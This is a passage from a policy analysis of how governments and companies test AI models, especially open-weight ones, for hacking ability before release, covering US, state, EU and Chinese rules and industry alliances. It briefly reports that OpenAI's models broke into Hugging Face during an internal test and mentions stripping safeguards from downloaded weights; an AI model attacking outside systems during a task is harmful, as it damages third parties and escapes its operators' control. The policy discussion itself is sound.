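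At the briefing on 4 August, officials told companies that the framework might expand to cover open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. There is no public sign that this has happened. The only version of the framework in the October index predates the briefing, but the index might not list a later amendment because Protect Democracy had requested only text completed by 1 August. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still counted the framework's coverage among the things the public did not know in mid-October.

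### The case for leaving open models out

One argument for the exemption is the burden of compliance. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* contends that precautionary rules burden open developers disproportionately. A month's review might matter little to OpenAI but seriously delay a young company that needs customers to adopt its new model before a better one appears.

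Competition with China makes delay more harmful. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to contain security risks without losing the technology race to China. The United States is already behind in open models. A full 30-day review would have lengthened the release-date gap of Amazon's Ergo from 175 days to 205, compared with 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. During that review, businesses that wanted an open model could have downloaded a stronger Chinese one.

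A better argument for the exemption is that testing American open models would currently reveal little new danger. Reflection's Beam did worse on hacking tests than the leading open models, all of which attackers could already download. When the White House briefed companies in August, no open model had matched the best closed American models. Officials with few qualified testers could reasonably assign them to the models most likely to introduce a new capability.

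The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because the framework already leaves out companies with less advanced systems. A start-up with a modest open model would be outside it even without the exemption. The exemption matters only for an open model that would otherwise count as state-of-the-art. Few companies can afford to build one, and two that can, Nvidia and Amazon, could manage a month's review.

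Nvidia was also better placed than most open developers to make its case. Its staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Mitchell reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. None of this proves that Nvidia brought about the exemption, but publishing the framework and the reasons for it would make it easier to tell.

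### The case for testing them

The main objection to the exemption is that it excludes open models from testing, when testing before release matters most for them because nobody can recall them afterwards. The framework that Zhipu's staff wrote with Concordia AI sets a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, while the American framework effectively sets no threshold for open models.

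Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned in August that the exemption would become harder to defend as open models approached closed ones in hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. Kimi is a Chinese model, so extending the framework to American open models would not have covered it. But its result is good evidence that an open model can, within half a year, reach the level that alarmed Washington, and an American company could publish the next one.

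The exemption also gives developers a slightly perverse incentive to publish a model's weights if they are unsure whether the closed version would need a review. The effect is probably small, because few companies would give away a valuable product to save a month. It could matter more for a company already undecided about publishing.

The best reason for exempting American open models is that they are well behind the frontier, but for the same reason, including them would be little burden. If the NSA applied the same fixed threshold to every American model, hardly any current open model would reach it, and their developers could carry on as before. Once an open model did reach it, the usual argument that the model adds nothing to existing risks would be much harder to make. A threshold would still create some uncertainty for open developers, especially if it stayed classified, but the government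 could reduce that uncertainty by telling them early whether a model was covered.

The exemption means that the government does not ask for an assessment of open models before release, but these models can still get some testing. CAISI and AISI have assessed several after launch, and a developer such as Amazon can request an assessment beforehand.

### How free developers are to refuse

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, and within ninety minutes the public had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 only to trusted partners that government agencies had designated. The bureau lifted the controls on both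 models on 30 June.

Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but in this case Americans lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic had no quick way to separate its foreign users from the rest. Protect Democracy says nobody had used this authority to control access to an AI model before.

OpenAI was the next company to limit a release. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to make the model available to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was more cautious in June,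 calling the order voluntary in form but noting the substantial government machinery behind it.

The Center for American Progress goes too far when it describes the controls on Anthropic as punishment for disobeying requests, because the government has not published its reasons for the directive. The suspicion is understandable, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, but the think tank itself accepts that another administration might have done the same. Rival companies may worry whatever the motive was. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

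Developers of the strongest closed models can therefore legally refuse testing, but they have good reason not to. This may get more models tested, but it is a poor substitute for published rules. Developers cannot tell which test results would lead to another directive, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. Nobody has evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under the current system.

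The same pressure would work less well on open models. Commerce could act against Mythos 5 because Anthropic controlled access to it. A ninety-minute deadline would achieve very little once an American company had published a model's weights. Officials could still pressure the company before it published them, but they would need to know by then what the model could do, and the exemption makes that less likely.

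### OpenAI's delay of Astra

Four days after the White House announced that the framework was complete, OpenAI decided to slow the release of Astra, but it attributed the decision to its own rules. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, above the "High" level it had used to judge gpt-oss. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

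On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model could discover unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating. The company still planned to release Astra, but with limits on its strongest hacking functions. When the safeguards flag an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, and a task running through the API will stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

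While Astra waited, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an older model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that in the company's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. A second group of defenders received GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters, but it still responded to only 2% of the requests, so the refusals must have come mainly from the model's training. The second group would still have had reason to keep an open model available.

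Astra is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can delay a release if the company keeps it. It is weaker evidence for the government's scheme, because OpenAI's own policy already required the delay. A company without such a policy might have released the same model in August, and OpenAI can change its policy whenever it likes. OpenAI also relied on stopping suspicious tasks and reserving some functions for approved customers, which was possible only because Astra is closed. If it had planned to publish the weights, it would have had to weaken the model itself, which Moonshot found difficult, or keep it private.

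### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain also relies on developers' cooperation to test closed models before release, and Forkast reports that OpenAI worked with AISI on further tests of Astra. AISI differs most clearly from the American framework in publishing many of its methods and results and including open models in its comparisons, so defenders can learn from its work even when a developer changes nothing. But AISI has the same timing problem. It could run only some of its tests on Kimi K3 before the weights came out, and anyone had been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro for weeks before AISI published its comparison of that model with Mythos 5.

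## Laws and proposals that would make testing compulsory

A voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that declines to take part. Most of the laws that legislators in the United States and Europe have passed to address this require developers to publish safety plans. Fewer require testing, and fewer still let a government stop a release. For open-weight models, a law also has to apply before the developer uploads the weights.

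### From SB 1047 to published safety plans

California came close to making testing compulsory in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) in training. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained.

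Publishers of open weights objected that they would have to answer for what strangers did with their models. Under the bill, the original developer kept some responsibility for altered copies unless someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one. An early draft also seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy, which is impossible once the weights are public, and amendments limited this duty to copies the developer controlled. The objection about altered copies is weaker now, because OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss has since shown that a developer can estimate what cheap fine-tuning would add to a model's abilities. Holding the developer to that estimate would not make it responsible for everything a stranger might do.

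Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill judged models by their size and cost, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, with bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make large developers publish their safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing such protocols.

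California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the duties cover open weights. But each developer chooses its own tests and decides what result would be too dangerous. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law does not let officials block a release.

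New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now much like California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban, the part of the bill closest to SB 1047.

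Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that skipped tests it had promised to run. But a company could publish several models between audits if it worked at the pace of Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months apart.

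These laws' definition of catastrophe also fits open weights badly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the California and New York laws, the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident. Damage from a downloadable hacking model would more likely come from many separate crimes. If criminals used one model for 2,000 break-ins costing $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come near SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

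### Three federal proposals

No federal law requires testing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more recent texts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

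| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revision of a bill pending in House committees since July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
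| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages, which drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws. The July version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision drops that provision, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with her, has not formally joined the revision.

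The MONITOR Act would make approval a condition of release. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December. Schiff (2026) had backed independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued that only legislation could bind every company. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. It would at least replace unpublished rules with a statute that companies could read and challenge.

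A regulator could not correct a mistaken approval of open weights, so a careful regulator would demand stronger evidence from open developers, or approve a hosted version first and the weights some months later. Either approach would put open developers at a disadvantage, but because of a real difference in risk.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them publicly. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and describes the proposal as a floor that states can build on. Beyer said in the same statement that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

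The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This seems to cover cases like the breach of Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models attacked an outside company during an internal test. Unless the final wording is broader, the rule would do little about the deliberate misuse that worries critics of open weights, because someone who uses a downloaded model for an attack intends the harm. Testing would have to address that misuse.

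The draft's timing is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, routine testing would start in mid-2028. Britain's NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will match the best closed models of December 2026, so the first compulsory tests would probably come after the releases that most needed testing.

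According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### What the legal texts do with weights and copies

The July text of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a law would apply to open weights, although Trahan's revision may change some of it. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which plainly includes publishing weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer offers a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

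That second provision suits the way Moonshot and Zhipu now release models. A company that launched a hosted service in July could not rely on its July assessment when it published the weights two weeks later. It would have to reassess the risk, knowing that its filters and account bans would no longer apply.

The duties depend on a developer's size. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework that sets risk thresholds, explains how it checks each model against them, and provides for a third party to assess the risk. An independent auditor must check every year that the developer follows it. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, also needs an assessment from a licensed independent verification organisation. According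 to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these organisations and have 180 days to write the main rules.

The size limits spare start-ups, but they also mean that a model's hacking ability doesn't determine how closely it is checked. A young company with little revenue could publish the most dangerous open model in the country and face fewer requirements than Amazon would for a weaker one.

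Under the bill, the assessor judges a model's risk acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both. An open model's benefits to defenders would count in its favour, as they did in Reflection's rating of Beam, so the law should require the assessor to state the risk separately from the benefits.

The July text sets a better baseline than most company policies, though not an entirely clear one. It excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so information still counts even if an earlier open model provides it. This prevents the drift that occurs in marginal-risk tests when each release raises the baseline for the next. However, the bill counts help with building a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a downloadable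 model already offers is public. Congress could remove this ambiguity by using the "other than a foundation model" wording in both places.

Modified copies of a model mostly fall outside these rules. The compute behind a modified model includes the original training as well as the later fine-tuning, so a copy of a frontier model with its safeguards removed may still be a frontier model. But the framework and audit rules don't apply to a criminal who removes the safeguards on rented processors, because that person has not spent $1 billion on AI development.

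The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts releasing an open-source system as deployment and treats anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system as a developer. It would require the Department of Energy to test any model above a compute threshold before the model reaches the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as real jailbreaks, and the fine for ignoring the law would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

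Defining anyone who modifies a model as a developer would help regulate companies that adapt a model and sell the result. But an anonymous person who removes the safeguards from GLM-5.3 will not submit the modified copy to the Department of Energy for testing before uploading it. In practice, the law can cover that copy only by requiring the original developer to test what such a person could produce. The July FRONTIER text doesn't expressly require this testing, known as worst-case fine-tuning, but the Under Secretary could add it to the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks.

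### Why a compute threshold may miss open models

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both start at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's main threshold is 10^25. A rule of thumb gives a model's training operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Moonshot's Kimi K2 of July 2025 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Later training would add something, but a version of this model was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by the end of that year.

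Its successors are much larger, and some may well cross the European threshold. To reach the American threshold, a model that used 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 170 trillion training tokens, or a great deal of further training after the initial run. Developers who get good results from less computing could therefore build dangerous models while staying below the threshold.

The July text would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper. But as methods improve, developers can reach the same level of hacking ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A short hacking test for any model near the threshold would be a better trigger than compute alone. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 supports this.

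### The European Union's open-source exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to compulsory testing now in force. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing the technical documents that closed developers keep for regulators and for businesses building on their models, if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

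The relief does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could spread across the European market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk, though its developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute based on its capabilities, so the Act does not rely on compute alone.

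Open models lose the exemption at this level because publishing documentation and weights doesn't reduce what people could do by misusing the model. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the threshold. Its preamble says early notice is especially important for planned open releases because ensuring compliance may be harder after release.

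Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They do the testing themselves and don't need approval to release a model. The Commission can run its own evaluations, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model's weights are open, an order to withdraw it would remove the official copies but not those that others have already downloaded.

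The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, sets out the details. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that developers must always examine, calls for outside evaluators in most cases, and requires developers to send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. Özcan and colleagues observe that the Code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring open models after release, and emphasises safeguards beforehand and warning downstream users about risks. Mistral committed to the Code, but Meta refused in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

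Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold sensibly spares the thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, but it also means that the original developer's testing is the only testing the Act reliably requires.

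The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, as the Act scheduled. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it kept the duty to test models with systemic risk.

### What China requires

China regulates AI services more than it regulates weights. Its Interim Measures of 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A service capable of influencing public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A company that only uploaded weights would not need either. Most leading publishers also run chatbots for Chinese users, so they go through the process anyway.

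Özcan and colleagues describe the measures as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. A model could meet those requirements and still be very good at breaking into networks. Zhipu presented its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 as its own decision, which is consistent with this description.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. Such standards could include a hacking test before publication, but the announcement did not create that test. If China did adopt one, it would affect more of the world's heavily used open models than any American law could, because Chinese companies publish most of them.

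### What OpenAI wants and why open developers object

Closed developers have also written proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint for federal law that appears to be OpenAI's. The blueprint would put a testing gate at CAISI, use private assessors and keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The institute replies that the gate would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also questions creating a private assessment industry for only about five frontier laboratories, since government testers might assess them faster and more independently.

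That figure of five suggests a system designed around the leading closed companies. If compulsory testing also covered capable open models, the testers would have to deal with more developers and assess altered versions of each model. If a law promised these tests without funding them, open developers would have to wait, and they could fairly complain that the delay amounted to a ban.

Compulsory testing would clearly serve OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company already pays for extensive testing and a requirement would cost it little extra while slowing cheaper open rivals. But OpenAI has also published open weights, and it would face the same requirement if it did so again. In a separate plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and a system that confines the best tools to a few organisations. The middle course matches its own practice of selling to vetted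 customers, but it is also a defensible way to help defenders whose requests closed models refuse.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might even make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The draft suggests that at least one closed developer wants fairly lenient laws for itself, which is evidence against the view that closed developers want strict laws to crush open competitors. A Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

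Open developers object most strongly to duties that assume continuing control, such as monitoring every user or recalling a model. A law that demanded either would in effect ban open weights. But an open developer can comply with a duty to test before publication as fully as a closed one can. Open developers also object to the cost and delay. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, though the company then signed the Code of Practice that summer. Its decision suggests that a medium-sized publisher of open weights can tolerate testing duties, at least when nobody has to approve the release.

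### Weights from abroad

The best objection to all these national laws is that an attacker can download a foreign model. If Congress made Amazon wait six months to publish Ergo, someone who wanted an open model for hacking would use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger. In Commey's terms, the law would hardly change how long adversaries waited for a substitute, but it would delay American businesses and defenders that cannot or will not use Chinese models.

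As long as American open models trail Chinese ones, their lag is a convincing argument against delaying them for long, but a much less convincing one against a test that takes a few weeks. An American company might still build an open model stronger than anything already available, and Congress is unlikely to pass a law in the two weeks between the model's launch and the upload of its weights.

One reply to the objection is to regulate the services that distribute and run foreign models. Özcan and colleagues count platforms among the "enablers" that governance should cover. Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could require it to withhold large models until someone had tested them. Chinese developers could still publish on Alibaba's repository, ModelScope, and anyone could share copies. The inconvenience might deter casual users for a while, but a competent criminal would find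 a dangerous model the same day.

Rules for companies that rent out computing power would be harder to avoid, at least for the largest models. They could require hosts to check their customers, watch for attacks and refuse to run models that had failed a test. But criminals could rent abroad or use stolen accounts, and smaller models will need less hardware as methods improve. A ban on running untested foreign models would also apply to defenders like Hugging Face's staff, who relied on GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. Customer checks and monitoring therefore look more useful than a ban.

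Governments can also make testing a condition of selling in their market. The EU applies its rules to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and the July FRONTIER text covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce. This gives a government some power over Moonshot, which wants paying customers abroad, but little over a company that gives its weights away and earns its money at home. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could work inside OpenAI's offices, but they would need the Chinese government's agreement to work inside Moonshot's.

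A developer can also stop licensing a model in a market where people can still download its weights. Meta withheld the rights to some of its Llama models from users in the EU, citing the regulatory environment. Companies that obey such a licence lose access to the model, but an attacker can ignore it and download the weights anyway. Market rules work best when the developer also sells a hosted version, because the government can then threaten revenue that the developer wants to keep.

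An agreement between states could deal with the problem at its source, but the precedents are poor. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain, endorsed open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration did not address the particular problems of advanced models. An agreement on hacking tests would need fewer countries. If the United States and China both required hacking tests before publication, the agreement would cover most of the strongest open models, and including France could extend it to Mistral.

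The US and Chinese governments both have networks full of old software, so each has a reason to want attackers to be less capable. Open weights also make some violations of a testing agreement easy to detect, since the other country can download the model and run the agreed tests itself. The model would already be public by then, but a country that found a breach could stop cooperating or restrict that developer's business. It would be harder to get either government to accept limits on companies it regards as national assets. The United States would be in a weak position to ask China to test open models before release while the US framework exempts American ones.

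## How testing could be coordinated across developers and governments

A national law can bind only companies that want to do business in the country, and under a voluntary scheme officials can test only what developers agree to show them. A testing alliance, in which developers or governments shared tests, testers or results, could fill some of these gaps. It could also give small publishers of open weights the kind of testing that only the largest companies can now afford. Several groups already share security work, but few test models before release.

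### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the largest coalition in favour of open models, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026. This was days after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and while Washington was considering whether to restrict Chinese open models. The coalition started with nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SpaceX, but not Google, Anthropic or OpenAI (Muncaster, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, 2026). By August it had more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

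The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic stayed out of the alliance because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons. He called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

The Alliance builds defensive tools. Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for bugs, debate whether they are real and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on digital identities for agents, so that companies can check which agents they let into their systems. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* also calls for "rigorous evaluation" of open models and asks businesses and governments to invest in shared attack simulators and other testing tools.

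But neither that launch statement nor the Open Secure AI Alliance's website commits any member to testing a model for hacking ability before publishing its weights. The partners include Amazon, Mistral and Reflection AI, which all publish weights. SpaceX's AI business used the launch to repeat its plan to publish the weights of its Grok models. The launch would also have been a natural place for a joint promise to test first.

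The Alliance's most developed proposal is for sharing information after something goes wrong. In August, staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members published draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one rule would require participants to notify affected customers within 72 hours. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the scheme to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the whole industry can learn from one crew's mistake.

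Aviation regulators also certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, but the Linux Foundation's account of SAFE includes no equivalent check on a model before release. SAFE would also collect little information about the deliberate misuse of open weights, because criminals won't report their own attacks. It could still help testers indirectly, because the draft suggests turning reported incidents into reusable tests.

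On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the two organisations described it as a neutral home for tools, shared standards and defensive practices.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum has only six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most mainly sell access to closed models, though several have also published weights. The Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum has also put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations. Each member still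 tests its own models under its own safety policy and decides for itself whether a model is too dangerous.

A common test would require agreement on what is too dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the members' policies and finds an emerging consensus that two abilities should trigger further action: giving people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. The members' individual thresholds differ more than this consensus suggests.

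| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond other public research or tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
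| Meta (first of three) | Compromise a company-sized network that follows best practice, from start to finish and without human help |

Meta's threshold is the easiest to turn into a test, but it leaves open how often a model must succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's Doing Life Advanced, a simulated company network with up-to-date patches, in one of ten attempts. Meta could say that one success is enough or that a model should succeed reliably. The Forum acknowledges a similar problem with words such as "significant", which leave each developer to judge how much help is too much.

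Another weakness of Amazon's wording is that it compares a model with publicly available research and tools. If those include open models, the baseline shifts, as it does in a marginal-risk test. Meta's description of a well-protected network stays the same, although what counts as best practice will change.

The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count modest help to many novices as well as dramatic help to one attacker. This matters most for open weights, because anyone can download them. A threshold based only on the most damaging single attack could miss most of the harm, as the single-incident rule in California's law may.

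### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

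The exchange showed that competitors can examine each other's products and publish unflattering findings. It has two large gaps as a precedent for testing open weights. The companies tested models that were already public, and they looked mainly at behavior, including flattery, invented facts and resistance to jailbreaks, rather than hacking ability.

Extending the exchange to unreleased models would be harder, because a rival would learn how good the next product was and roughly when to expect it. Access also depends on goodwill between competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that same summer for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would keep allowing safety evaluations. An outside institute could run the same tests without a commercial interest in the results.

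In August 2026 OpenAI organised a much larger joint effort, a letter on cyber defence signed by more than 120 companies, including Microsoft and Google. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI*, the signatories want organisations to fix their worst weaknesses now and AI developers to provide tools, training and support to hospitals, water utilities and others with small security budgets. These sensible requests would help defenders whichever kind of model an attacker used. But they concern what defenders do with AI, and TechRadar mentions no commitment to test models before release.

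On 29 September, Nvidia and the three companies that had stayed out of its Alliance joined Meta and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Audits could make each company's own tests more trustworthy, but they would not create a shared test.

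### Governments testing together

Government institutes have come closest to shared testing before release. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models came out. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI also let both institutes evaluate and help strengthen their safeguards in 2025.

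The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 extended this work to a Chinese open model. The institutes published it before the planned release of the weights, so Moonshot could in principle have changed its plans. The result gave Moonshot no strong reason to do so, because Kimi K3 performed well below the best closed models. Nobody had said what would have to happen if the result were worse.

A wider network of state institutes has existed since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its first joint exercise, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had published four months earlier. A later exercise, in July 2025, included a cybersecurity part led by AISI. Members ran these exercises mainly to find out why different testers get different results from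 the same model. They did not use them to decide whether a developer should release a model, but they would need this kind of groundwork to make such decisions together.

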